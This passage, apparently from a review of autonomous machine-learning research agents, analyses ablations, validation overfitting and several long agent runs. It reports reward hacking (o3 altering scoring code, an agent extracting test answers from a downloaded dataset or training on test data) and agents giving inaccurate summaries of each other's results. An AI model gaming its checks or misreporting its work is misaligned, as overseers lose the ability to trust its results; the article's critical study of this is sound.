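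It is unclear how much of the gain came from the ablations. MLE-STAR also had web search, which led it to newer image models than AIDE used, and separate checks for data leakage and unused data. The paper's ablation studies vary the language model and the method of combining programs but never turn off the ablation step. The largest improvements came in the early rounds, which Nam and colleagues attribute to the ablations finding the most influential blocks first. However, most searches improve fastest at the start, when there is more left to fix.

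The reasoning behind step 3 also has a gap, because the part that causes the greatest loss when removed does not necessarily have the most room for improvement. Removing the data-loading code would be disastrous, but rewriting it would probably gain nothing.

One published example shows how the agent interprets its results for a LightGBM model that predicts which passengers vanished from a fictional spaceship.

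| Version | Validation accuracy | The agent's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 81.96% | |
| Without rescaling of numerical features | 81.02% | Scaling makes a small positive contribution |
| Without one-hot encoding of categories | 78.86% | Encoding matters most |
| Without filling in missing values | 81.96% | Filling in values has no significant effect |

The interpretation of the second row is doubtful. LightGBM's decision trees split each feature at a threshold, so rescaling should make almost no difference. The drop was 13 of about 1,391 passengers, and the agent didn't repeat the run with another seed. The last row is suspicious because the accuracy matches the full program's in every printed digit, and the training log shows the same number of features and bins (the groups into which LightGBM sorts feature values). LightGBM can handle missing values without help, so the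 result may be genuine. But the script may also have failed to switch the step off, in which case the agent compared the program with itself. A careful researcher would check the code before reporting either effect.

These errors did little harm to the search because the agent only needed to find the most influential block, and encoding had a large enough effect to stand out. The summary would still be unreliable as a scientific finding.

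Ablations can also mislead a search. In another run of this contest, without the leakage check, the agent built features from the answer column. Validation accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.8%, while test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 73.4%. An ablation scored on validation data would rank the leaking features among the most valuable parts of the program.

### How DAGLoop plans around dependencies

If part B of a system needs something that part A provides, an agent learns nothing about B by testing it without A. *DAGLoop* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that writes down such dependencies before it runs any tests. The name refers to a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop.

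1. A language model splits a proposed method into design decisions. For each decision it states the expected effect, the conditions the decision needs, and a test with a pass mark.
2. Each decision becomes a node with its test, and an arrow runs to it from every decision it directly depends on. A second language model reviews the plan, and software checks the graph for loops and missing prerequisites.
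3. The agent works through the graph in order. For each decision, it compares a control version, which contains the baseline and all prerequisites, with a version that adds the decision.
4. It records the result together with the code and conditions. If a run fails, the agent debugs it. If a valid run misses its pass mark, the agent reconsiders the design.
5. It assembles the decisions that passed and scores the complete program. The records then guide the next design.

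Written as a formula, the effect of decision i, given a set C of decisions already in place, is

δ(i | C) = f(C ∪ {i}) − f(C)

where f is the score. Wang and colleagues prove that the scores of the baseline and the full method cannot determine even the sign of this effect. In the earlier example, those scores are 70 and 78. If A alone scores 72, then B adds 6 points. If A alone scored 80, B would cost 2 points, and the baseline and full method would still score 70 and 78.

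Some decisions are useful only because they prepare for another. DAGLoop tests these with a property check instead of a performance measurement. In one task, the agent had to speed up a program that matches rows between two tables. The first decision was to build a new lookup table, and its test required only that no correctness checks fail. The second was to use that table for faster searches, which cut the running time from 74.8 seconds to 0.04. If two decisions work only together, the agent can test them as a group and attribute the result to the group.

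The results depend heavily on the graph. With no arrow between A and B, the agent would compare each with the baseline and measure a gain of 2 points for A and 1 for B. With an arrow from A to B, it would measure 2 for A and 6 for B. With the reverse arrow, it would measure 7 for A and 1 for B. A joint test would give 8 for the pair. One language model draws the arrows and another reviews them, so a wrong assumption about how the method works can make a measurement misleading even if every run is correct.

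DAGLoop averaged 0.6459 on the 36 tasks of AutoLab, which range from speeding up code to training models, while Terminus-2, a standard agent, averaged 0.5831. Both used the model GLM-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort. DAGLoop won 19 tasks, tied 7 and lost 10. Two tasks on which Terminus-2 scored almost zero account for about three quarters of the lead; without them, the averages are 0.633 and 0.617. DAGLoop ran only once per task in this comparison.

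The evidence is stronger in three other comparisons, where Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and averaged two runs per task for both agents. DAGLoop led by 0.09 to 0.12, or by 0.05 to 0.10 without the same two tasks. The explicit plan may help more when the model reasons less on its own. However, they removed the agents' overall time limits, so DAGLoop may have gained some of its lead by running more experiments.

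This study tested the ablation step itself, which the MLE-STAR study did not. The researchers compared the full system with three reduced versions on six tasks, running each version twice per task.

| Version | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Full DAGLoop | 0.5374 |
| Plain chronological history instead of structured records | 0.5173 |
| Each decision tested without its prerequisites | 0.5002 |
| No tests of individual decisions, only of complete programs | 0.4911 |

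Testing decisions without their prerequisites improved the score by only 0.009 over not testing them individually. Most of the benefit appeared when the tests kept the prerequisites in place. The full version scored highest on all six tasks, although the differences are small given only two runs each.

At least five of those six tasks are about making code run faster, where repeated measurements vary little compared with results from training a model. DAGLoop's performance tests require an improvement above a threshold set in advance, but that threshold can be zero. In one encryption task, a drop in running time from 0.0467 to 0.0459 seconds counted as a gain. With a zero threshold and one training run per version, a useless change would pass about half the time, and more often if the agent kept the best of several attempts. The protocol allows repeated measurements and a higher threshold,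 but someone has to set them.

Wang and colleagues also ran DAGLoop on the 18 machine-learning tasks of FML-bench, and it improved on the starting code in every one. They report one result per task and no results from a competing agent, so the results show that the system works on such tasks but not that its ablations caused the improvement.

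## Whether the best validation score means a better model

Most of the agents described so far choose their final result by its validation score. That score can rise in three ways without the model improving. A run may get a lucky random seed. An agent that keeps adjusting its program in response to the same validation set may fit the quirks of those examples, which researchers call adaptive overfitting. Or the program may exploit a flaw in the scoring code and get a high score without doing the task. Scoring the winner again with new seeds or on new data helps tell these causes apart.

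| Cause of the high score | New seeds, same validation set | New test data |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky seed | Score falls back | Score falls back |
| Adaptive overfitting | Score mostly holds | Score falls back |
| Exploited scoring code | Score holds | Score holds if the same code does the scoring |

### The best of many equal trials

Suppose a sweep tries 100 configurations of the film-review classifier, all equally good, and their scores differ only by seed noise that follows a bell curve. The probability that one score falls less than x standard deviations above the average is Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability that all 100 do is Φ(x)¹⁰⁰. This equals one half when Φ(x) is about 0.993, so the median of the highest score is about 2.46 standard deviations above the average. Its mean is slightly larger, at 2.51. The winner therefore scores about 2.5 standard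 deviations above the average through seed noise alone.

Dodge and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.28 points on film reviews. With that spread, the winner's lead would be 0.70 points, and the best of 16 equal trials would lead by 0.49 points. If the team ran 16 trials with augmentation and only one without, it would see an average gain of about half a point even if augmentation did nothing.

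Agents that keep editing one program, such as autoresearch, have the same problem in another form. If no edit has any effect, the k-th score in the sequence is the highest so far with probability 1/k. A baseline followed by 99 useless edits will produce an average of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2 apparent improvements. The best score in the log would rise quickly at first and more slowly later, much as it does in a successful search.

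Repeating runs reduces the overstatement, but some ways of repeating them are much more efficient than others. The table again assumes 100 equally good configurations and a standard deviation of 0.28 points.

| Procedure | Total runs | Average overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Report the best single run | 100 | 0.70 |
| Run every configuration with five seeds, report the best average | 500 | 0.31 |
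| Rerun the top five with five new seeds each, report the best new average | 125 | 0.15 |
| Rerun only the winner with five new seeds, report the new average | 105 | 0 |

The last two procedures work only if the team discards the original scores. Averaging the winner's lucky run with four new ones would still overstate its score by 0.14 points.

Running more seeds doesn't correct for the validation set being a random sample. Suppose two configurations have the same true accuracy but consistently disagree on 35 of the 873 validation sentences, with one right and the other wrong. If each of these sentences is equally likely to favour either configuration, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √35, or about 6 sentences. That is 0.7 points, however many seeds the team runs. Scoring the winner on a fresh test set removes both this bias and the seed bias from its reported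 score. But if the team uses that test set to pick the best of several models, the winner's test score is biased again.

In a real sweep some configurations are better than others, so the winner usually is better than average, though by less than its score suggests. If true quality has standard deviation τ across configurations and noise has standard deviation σ, and both follow bell curves, the share of the winner's lead that is real is on average

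τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If the standard deviations of true quality across candidates (τ) and of noise in the validation score (σ) are both 0.28 points, the best of 100 candidates scores about 1.0 point above the average, and half of that lead reflects higher true quality. Late in a search, when the remaining candidates are nearly equal, τ might be only 0.1. The winner would then score about 0.75 points above the average, but only 0.08 points of that would reflect higher true quality.

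### Choosing by validation score on MLE-bench

In long agent runs, this kind of selection can reduce the number of medals an agent wins. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested AIDE and three agents of their own, called AIRA, on the 22 easier contests of MLE-bench. The AIRA agents differed in how they chose which program to work on next. One used a greedy search, one used a tree search that also revisits less-tested programs, and one kept a population of programs and combined them. Each program reported its own score from five-fold cross-validation, which divides the training data into five parts and uses each part once for validation. At the end, the agent submitted the program with the best reported score.

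When the researchers picked each agent's final program by its test score instead of its validation score, medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points (the detailed results give 9 to 11.6). The agents' normal medal rates with DeepSeek R1, the main language model, were around 40% to 47%. So the agents had often written a program that would have won a medal but submitted a different one.

In a further test, the agents used test scores throughout the search as well as for the final choice.

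| Agent | Rise in medal rate with test scores throughout (points) |
|---|---|
| AIRA, tree search | 9.4 |
| AIRA, evolutionary | 12.4 |
| AIRA, greedy | 15.0 |
| AIDE | 16.6 |

Correcting only the final choice closed this gap for the tree-search and evolutionary agents. For the two greedy agents, it closed more than 60% of the gap but not all of it, presumably because a misleading score does more harm to an agent that always builds on its current best program. In AIDE's runs, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising over 24 hours, while the true rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

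These figures overstate how much a better selection method could gain. Choosing the highest test score among many programs benefits from luck on the test set, so it would win more medals than a random choice even if all the programs were equally good. The gap therefore does not prove that the agents overfitted, because noisy validation scores could produce much of it.

### Hidden and consistent evaluation

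A follow-up study tested this explanation. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, built a new agent that no longer scores its own work. Their method, Hidden Consistent Evaluation, has four steps:

1. Before the search, split the labelled data at random into 80% for training, 10% for search and 10% for final selection. Every candidate program uses the same split.
2. Give the agents only the training labels.
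3. Score each program on the search data in a separate container, and show the agents only the score.
4. After the search ends, choose the final program by its score on the selection data, which has played no part until then.

The researchers ran the system with and without this method on 30 MLE-bench contests. They measured percentile rank, the share of leaderboard entrants the agent would have beaten.

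| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score their own programs | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Hidden Consistent Evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |

The paper's text gives slightly smaller gains than this table implies, 13.0 and 18.4 points. The agent did not improve with two more days of computing when it used self-reported scores, but it kept improving under hidden evaluation, even though it had a fifth less training data. Choosing the final program by test score would have added only about 4 percentile points.

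It made little difference whether the researchers chose the final programs using the search data or the untouched selection data. If the agents had been overfitting to the search data, choosing with the selection data should have given clearly better programs. The researchers concluded that the decline in earlier studies came from noisy and inconsistent evaluation, not from memorised validation data, though they expect that real overfitting could appear with more compute. They switched hidden labels, external scoring and fixed splits on or off together, so their comparison can't show how much each contributed.

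An agent's self-reported score can be badly wrong, as in one of the paper's examples. In a contest to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, an agent stored the correct outcomes as text but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, whatever the model predicted. A search that ranks programs by this score will keep that program as its best until the end. The more programs an agent tries, the more likely it is that one of them contains such a bug, which the search will then select for its score.

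FML-bench also computes every score outside the agent. Zou and colleagues used it to compare six agents and found that validation and test improvement differed by an average of 0.025 to 0.045 on their scale, or roughly 13% to 30% of each agent's test improvement. These differences ignore direction, so they include runs where the test result was better than the validation result.

### One-bit feedback and short prompts

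Direct evidence also suggests that agents overfit less than one might fear. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) ran agents based on Claude Opus on eight datasets, including census records, images, film reviews and text for language modelling. The agents could not see the validation examples. A separate program scored each model on them and recorded its score on a holdout set, which served as a test set. When the agents received ordinary numerical feedback, validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight datasets, in some cases over several hundred iterations.

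The researchers then restricted what the agents could learn from the validation set. After each submission, an agent received one bit instead of a score, indicating whether the model had beaten its best so far. On all eight datasets, these agents did as well on the holdout set as agents with full scores, or slightly better. Apparently the agents had been choosing between approaches whose effects were large enough that the exact score added little.

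In a second experiment, another agent read the full record of a search and condensed the winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent then had to rebuild the model from this prompt and the training data, without the original code or any validation scores. The researchers also tried a limit of 64 tokens, and one prompt of that length, for the film reviews, specified a compact version of BERT, an optimizer, a learning rate of 0.00002, a weight decay of 0.01 and a batch size of 32. A prompt this short has little room for the quirks of particular validation examples.

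The rebuilt models matched the originals at 38 of 41 checkpoints, the points at which the first agent reached a new best score. But a match only meant coming within 5% of the original score, which is lenient on some datasets. On film reviews, the agents with one-bit feedback reached about 94.3% accuracy, so anything above 89.5% would have counted as a match, including the 91.1% average of agents that received no strategy. The threshold is also lenient on the census data. On a synthetic gene-expression dataset, the strategy prompts clearly mattered, since agents without a strategy prompt averaged 61.8%, compared with 74.9% for agents with one-bit feedback.

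### The description-length bound

A counting argument explains why limited feedback protects against overfitting. Take a model that someone chose without looking at the validation set. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its error rate on n validation examples differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Now suppose that the validation set can influence the final model only by selecting one of M possible messages. Then only M different models could ever result, and the chance that any of them has a gap above ε is at most M times as large. Setting this chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives

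ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

With one-bit feedback, the message is the agent's history of "improved" and "not improved" answers. Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 submissions and at most 7 improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the number of possible histories up to the j-th improvement is the number of ways to place the other j − 1 among the remaining 49 submissions. To make the guarantee hold for all seven improvements at once with 95% confidence, each gets δ = 0.05/7. For 5,000 validation examples, the results are:

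| Improvement | Possible histories | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.4 |
| Fourth | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| Seventh | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

Fourteen million possible histories only double the bound, because the bound depends on the logarithm of M. If the agent saw 50 exact accuracies instead, each could take 5,001 values, and the same formula would give a bound of about 21 points. For a random sweep over 100 configurations fixed in advance, M is 100 and the bound is 2.9 points.

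For classification, a sharper inequality reduced the bounds in the experiments to between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and the observed gaps between validation and holdout scores were 0.0 to 1.9 points. These bounds are tight enough to confirm large improvements but not a 0.6-point gain from augmentation. With only 873 validation sentences, the bound at the seventh improvement would be 11 points, which is too wide to be of much use. An "improved" answer may also come from a lucky random seed.

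The bound assumes that the researchers set the limits on submissions and improvements before the run, and that the agent's language model did not memorise the validation data during its own training. Bertran and colleagues think such memorisation is unlikely, because the agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, but nearly all the datasets are public. The formula gives no useful guarantee for the short prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would allow a gap of about 20 points for a 32-token prompt, so the case for short prompts depends on the experiments.

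### An attempt to make agents overfit

If a short prompt can't convey the quirks of a validation set, a fresh agent working from one should fail to reproduce a score that depends on them. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples with their labels and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. For several tasks they also shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 images, or added wrong labels. The agents soon began to train on the validation data.

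At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Fresh agents then tried to rebuild each model from a prompt of up to 128 tokens. They fell more than 5% short of the validation score at all 38, a sensitivity of 100%. They fell that far short at 6 of the other 64, so the specificity was 91%.

The test therefore detects blatant overfitting well. It provides little information about subtler cases, since a sweep that overstates its accuracy by one point would fall far below both thresholds. The 102 checkpoints are also not independent, because they came from a small number of runs. False alarms would matter more where overfitting is rare. If 5% of checkpoints were overfitted, about two thirds of the alarms would be false.

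### Why the findings differ

The losses on MLE-bench and the small gaps on the eight datasets probably differ mainly because of who computed the score. AIRA's programs split the data and scored themselves, whereas Bertran and colleagues kept the validation data and scoring out of the agents' reach. The AIRA2 experiment supports this explanation, because the decline disappeared when the researchers moved the scoring outside the agent.

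Bertran and colleagues also used at least 5,000 validation examples in their main experiments, while some MLE-bench contests have far less data, which makes any selection noisier. The different measures add to the contrast. Bertran and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy itself, whereas the medal rate counts a model slightly below the medal threshold as a complete failure, so a tiny difference in accuracy can change the rate.

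Adaptive overfitting seems a smaller danger than lucky seeds and faulty scoring when an agent runs a few hundred trials against a large, hidden and fixed validation set. This conclusion doesn't extend to agents that can read the validation examples, or to much longer searches on small datasets.

### Exploiting the scoring code

A hidden validation set offers no protection if the agent can interfere with the scoring. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 sometimes altered the scoring code or retrieved stored answers instead of solving the problem. METR found this in 0.7% of runs on a broad collection of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, and on one RE-Bench task it happened in every run.

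On RE-Bench the model could read the entire scoring function, which may have made it more likely to consider exploits and better able to find them. Harder tasks or different software around the model could also explain the difference. On one task, METR tried adding instructions such as not to cheat, with 20 runs for each, and they had almost no effect. METR knew of only one comparable case among human experts, even though they had a financial incentive to score well on its tasks.

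The true rates may be higher, because METR's two methods for finding suspicious runs each missed cases that the other caught. Even a low rate is a problem when an agent selects the best of many results. If each of 100 trials had an independent 0.7% chance of containing a successful exploit, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one did, and that trial would probably have the highest score.

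Other models besides o3 show the same pattern. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tools and found that reinforcement learning made exploits much more common. For example, DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, a related model with extensive reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. Rates rose with task length, and models with almost no exploits on the standard tasks produced some on harder versions. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes a growing number of cases on realistic code optimization tasks, so the behaviour does not require impossible or artificial problems.

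The newest models' final submissions in TasteVal were clean, which is encouraging, but the models could not access the scoring code, so the result can't show what they would do with the access that o3 had.

Agents can also take other shortcuts when the scoring is out of their reach. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks, where it beat the published record on 11. When they read the code by hand, they found problems with 5 of the 11 results. In the worst case, a question-answering task about finance, the agent had downloaded the public dataset, extracted the test answers and looked them up. It got a perfect score, while the published record was 0.78. On another task it had trained on the test examples. The other three were less clear-cut, because the agent had used pretrained models that had probably seen the benchmark or had learned a closely related task. The agents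 had the same configuration as in the MLE-bench runs, but hiding the labels could not help when the agent could download the answers.

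## Reports from long unattended runs

Several people and companies have let agents run experiments on their own projects for days or weeks. Their reports cover longer and messier work than most benchmarks do. But the people who wrote them usually built the system too, and none of the projects below ran a sweep algorithm with the same computing budget as the agents.

### Karpathy's two-day run

In March 2026 Karpathy left a private version of autoresearch running for two days on a 12-layer model from nanochat, an open-source project for training small language models cheaply. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped.

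Karpathy then applied the changes together to a 24-layer model. The project's main measure is how long eight H100 processors take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. Karpathy reports in nanochat's *Leaderboard* that this time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a reduction of 11%.

Luck is an unlikely explanation, because Karpathy repeated the runs. Seven runs of the old version averaged a CORE score of 0.2571, barely above GPT-2's 0.2565, and three scored below GPT-2. Five runs of the new version averaged 0.2690. The old scores have a standard deviation of about 0.005, so if the new ones vary as much, the difference between the averages is nearly four times its standard error.

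About three quarters of the time saved came from training on less text. Karpathy cut the amount from 9.5 tokens per parameter to 8.7, and the improved model still beat the target. The CORE score would have allowed a further cut, but the validation loss had only fallen from 0.71854 to 0.71808 bits per byte, and Karpathy wanted to keep it below the old value. The speed-up therefore depends partly on which measure limits the cut.

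The larger model's results also address two common objections. One, quoted by VentureBeat, was that so many experiments might "spoil" the validation set. Another, on Hacker News, was that five-minute runs might favour changes that speed up early learning but limit the final result. Changes that only suited the validation set or the first minutes of training would probably not have raised CORE in a model twice as deep.

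The evidence for each individual change is weaker because the leaderboard shows only their combined effect. Even if none of the 700 changes had done anything, keeping each one that set a new best score would have produced about six apparent improvements on average, so a few of the 20 may be useless. Garry's List quotes an interim count of 29 kept changes after 276 experiments. If that count comes from the same run, the agent kept some changes that are not in the final list.

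Settings also don't always carry over between model sizes. Earlier in 2026, Karpathy found that nanochat's batch size, tuned on the 12-layer model, was too small for a 26-layer one, so he doubled it.

According to VentureBeat, the agent caught oversights in attention scaling and regularization that Karpathy had missed. A separate overnight run of 126 experiments lowered the loss of a smaller model from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte. The improvements in that run included a smaller batch, a deeper network and new settings for weight decay and initialization. Most of these would fit in an ordinary search space, and Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that without more specific instructions the agent seems to default to something like hyperparameter tuning.

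In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a related project for fast training. Training time fell again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. The agent also wrote new model code, some of which helped, including a gate that mixes information between neighbouring tokens and an extra connection between layers. People had already published these ideas, but a sweep algorithm could not have read the project and turned them into code.

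Kahn cites critics who said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML. Karpathy replied that older architecture-search methods were "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. Ferreira and colleagues' controlled comparison gives the critics some support on plain tuning, since TPE did about as well as the best agents.

Other users' reports are harder to assess. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% gain after 37 overnight experiments, but they used internal company data, so outsiders cannot check the result. VentureBeat describes 35 agents on a shared network that ran 333 experiments and "independently rediscovered" techniques such as tied embeddings. "Rediscovered" is too strong, because the training data for the agents' language models almost certainly covered these techniques.

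### The dashcam campaign

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) describes a much longer run and gives an unusually detailed account of its silent bugs. Two agents, one based on Claude Opus and one on Gemini 2.5 Pro, spent 27 days looking for a model that could distinguish dashcam clips of collisions and near misses from clips of ordinary driving. They used Orze, Li's system for running experiments, to complete 10,469 experiments on 16 H100 processors. Language-model fees came to about $2,000.

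The score was average precision, which measures how well a model ranks collision clips above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5 here, because half the clips show a collision or near miss. The search worked as follows:

1. An agent reads the 20 best configurations so far, a summary of recent experiments and reports of the last ten failures.
2. It writes three to five new configurations. Each specifies a backbone (a pretrained network that processes the video frames), an encoder (a network that combines the frames over time), a pooling method, a loss function and training settings.
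3. An automatic sweep expands promising configurations into variants, for example with other learning rates.
4. Orze drops near-duplicates, trains the models and adds their scores to the leaderboard.

When an experiment crashed, Orze sent the error message to a language model, which diagnosed the fault and proposed a code change. The first repair worked in 52 of 64 cases (81%). Typical repairs reduced the batch size when memory ran out, guarded against invalid numbers or handled missing files.

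Four silent bugs persisted until people found them, about two and a half weeks into the campaign, judging by Li's dates.

| Fixed | Bug | Best score after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| | (before any fix) | 0.8478 |
| 25 February | Evaluation loaded the wrong data splits | Not reported |
| 26 February | The training code ignored the choice of loss function | 0.8851 |
| 27 February | The code always averaged over frames, whatever pooling method the configuration named | 0.8962 |
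| 27 February | Evaluation handled padding differently from training | 0.9245 |

Because of the first bug, Orze scored 8,730 experiments on contaminated test data. Data leakage usually inflates scores, so the best score should have fallen once people repaired the splits. Li gives no score between the first and second repairs, so it is unclear whether the best score fell.

Because of the second bug, the training code ignored a setting called γ until 26 February. Many configurations specified focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies confidently, and γ controls how much less. The agents could vary γ from 0.5 to 5, but any difference between those runs came from other settings or from noise. The pooling bug had the same effect on the choice between four pooling methods. Two runs with the same seed that differed only in γ should have had identical scores,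 which an automated check could have detected.

Every crash gave the agents an error message, but these bugs produced no comparable signal. The agents wrote configuration files and received scores, and Li concludes that they could not verify what the code in between did. A sweep algorithm is in nearly the same position, but a language model could have read the training code if the system had prompted it to.

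### Why most of the progress was bug repair

After thousands of experiments, the best score was still 0.8478 when the repairs began. It then rose by 0.0767, with a jump at each of the last three repairs. Someone who saw only the graph of the best score over the 27 days could easily mistake this rise for the result of a successful search.

Li fitted a curve to the best score after N experiments:

best score = a − b·N^(−c)

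Here a is the level that the search approaches, b sets the initial gap from that level, and c sets how fast the gap closes. Over the full campaign, c was 0.34, so halving the remaining gap takes about 8 times as many experiments. For the 3,003 experiments after the last repair, c was 0.11, so halving the gap takes about 545 times as many. Li infers that bug repairs caused most of the improvement over the full campaign.

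The inference is reasonable, but the curves add little support for it. The fit over the full campaign is poor, with an R² of 0.47 (1 would be a perfect fit). The later fit has an R² of 0.93, but Li found that shuffling the same results still gives an average of 0.81, because a running best score never falls.

Some of the rise may also have come from the search, since the agents kept trying new configurations between repairs. Rerunning one fixed configuration before and after each repair would have separated the effect of the repairs from that of the search, and would have taken only a few short runs.

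### Problems in the dashcam paper

Li, the paper's only author, built the system it evaluates. The account of the bugs is the most believable part because it makes the system look worse. The claims in the system's favour have several problems.

Li reports two ranges of scores and does not reconcile them. The highest score in the list of best configurations is 0.9245, but in the comparison with random search, the agents reach 0.985 within 50 experiments of the last repair and 0.990 within 500. Both are average precision for the same task, and the best score of a whole campaign cannot be lower than the best score of a part of it. The two analyses may have used different data or scoring code. Remaining data leakage could also explain the higher scores, since 0.985 would be a remarkably large improvement over 0.9245.

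The comparison favours the agents, because their 50 trials came after weeks of earlier experiments, while random search started with no information. Before those trials, the agents had already learned from the leaderboard to use V-JEPA 2, a backbone pretrained on video that all of the 100 best results use. The agents reached 0.985 and random search reached 0.965. A fair test would have started the agents again from an empty leaderboard.

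The paper's title says the agents were not only tuning hyperparameters. The main evidence is an analysis of variance, which separates the variation in scores between architectures (combinations of backbone and encoder) from the variation within them. Architecture accounted for 94% of the variance in 838 experiments after the repairs. When Li weighted the combinations equally by taking ten experiments from each, the share fell to 50%.

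Even the lower figure does not show that the agents did more than an ordinary sweep. The share depends on which options the agents tried, and including a very bad backbone raises it. The best score with the DINOv3-B backbone was 0.556, little better than chance. Among experiments with V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variance. The most important decision was therefore which of six pretrained backbones to use, and random search can find a good one too. The best results in Li's random baseline all used V-JEPA 2.

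Li also reports that architecture explained 75% of the variance on a second collision dataset, where a different backbone performed best. That test used 31 randomly chosen configurations and no agents, so it is not evidence of how agents search. With so few experiments spread over many combinations, architecture can also seem to explain a large share of the variance by chance.

Some of the counts also conflict. The appendix lists four bugs and 8,730 affected experiments, while the limitations section lists three bugs and about 8,975. The 8,730 experiments from before the first repair and the 3,003 from after the last add up to 11,733, which is more than the campaign's total. Changes in logging left 78% of the experiments without a reliable record of which agent proposed them.

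The winning score is uncertain even if the code was correct by the end. The agents picked the winner from thousands of trials using a validation set of only 177 clips. The top three configurations scored 0.9245, 0.9206 and 0.9203, and these differences are far too small to rank them on so few clips. The rank correlation between validation and test scores was 0.71, so the configuration with the best validation score may well not be the best on new clips.

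### Prime Intellect's NanoGPT speedrun

Public contests allow a more direct comparison with people. The NanoGPT speedrun is a community contest to train a small language model efficiently. METR (2026) recommends it as evidence because it has a record of human progress over time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that took part in one version of the contest for two weeks.

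In that version, entrants may change only the optimizer and related settings such as the learning rate, weight decay and initialization. They try to reach a target validation loss in as few training steps as possible, and must repeat their runs to rule out lucky seeds. The two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, together made about 10,000 runs, which took about 14,000 H200 hours. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 needed by the best human entry, and Codex reached it in 2,950.

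People intervened about 100 times during the run, so it was less autonomous than its title suggests. Most of these were only progress checks, but people also stepped in when an agent broke the rules, spent too long on one method or needed a restart. Early on, they had to explain that the goal was to keep beating each new record, not to stop once the agents got below 3,500 steps. The instructions had included this from the start.

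Both agents relied heavily on human ideas. Claude reached 3,100 steps in the first round, and both agents reached about 3,040 in the second. Human entrants then overtook them, and the agents regained the lead by combining and tuning methods from public entries. Claude found one of the most useful methods, Contra-Muon, only because people restarted it and it read the latest entries again. In a separate round, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

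Prime Intellect also found that the agents didn't always tune a new optimizer's learning rate first, and so dropped some promising methods too early. In the first round, for example, this happened with the related optimizers Shampoo and SOAP. Both agents' final programs used a form of SOAP, which suggests that the early rejection was a mistake. Codex also stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling, although much of a run's improvement can come in that last phase.

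Ablations were useful but rare, because the agents tended to add components and seldom tried removing them. About 5% of the runs were for pruning, which here meant removing one component at a time. In the last round, a thorough pruning of Claude's program, with some settings retuned, saved about 20 steps, a third of Claude's final lead over the human record, because several components had been hurting performance. Prime Intellect credits Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, with an early reminder to prune and to measure noise.

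The two agents failed in different ways as the days went on. Claude repeatedly said it had run out of options and waited for instructions, which wasted about 22 hours in the first round. Codex almost never stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few hyperparameters.

The agents' own summaries were unreliable. Claude reported that Codex had never repeated its results with other seeds, but Codex had done so under different file names. A monitoring agent reported Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex already had a repeated result at 2,949. The monitoring agent left out that result because Codex had not formally saved it to the project's history, yet it counted unsaved results from Claude. Prime Intellect caught these errors by checking the run logs. A team that read only the summaries would have been wrong about which agent was ahead.

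### AgentJet's batch-size study

*AgentJet* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Alibaba, describes a sweep that agents carried out with almost no help. A researcher asked how small the batch size could be and still train an 8-billion-parameter model well on competition mathematics, and whether the answer depends on the maximum response length. A "leader" agent planned three stages of experiments and sent written instructions to "worker" agents, which ran the experiments on separate machines. The study took about three days and 19 jobs.

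The agents handled the logistics well. The leader wrote down in advance how it would respond to different patterns in the results, and used the results of each stage to choose the settings for the next. When one job stopped halfway, the worker saved the partial results and the leader started a clean rerun. The final account included both sets of results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training for each limit on response length.

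| Batch size | 8,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 12,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 36.7 | 48.3 |
| 2 | | 41.7 | 48.3 |
| 3 | | 43.3 | |
| 4 | | 45.0 | 56.7 |
| 8 | 38.3 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
| 16 | 35.0 | 53.3 | 60.0 |
| 32 | | 51.7 | |
| 64 | | 50.0 | |

The leader concluded that 16 was the smallest batch size that performed well at 10,000 tokens. At 12,000 tokens, it recommended 4 as the cheapest stable choice and 16 as the best. It advised against 32 and above.

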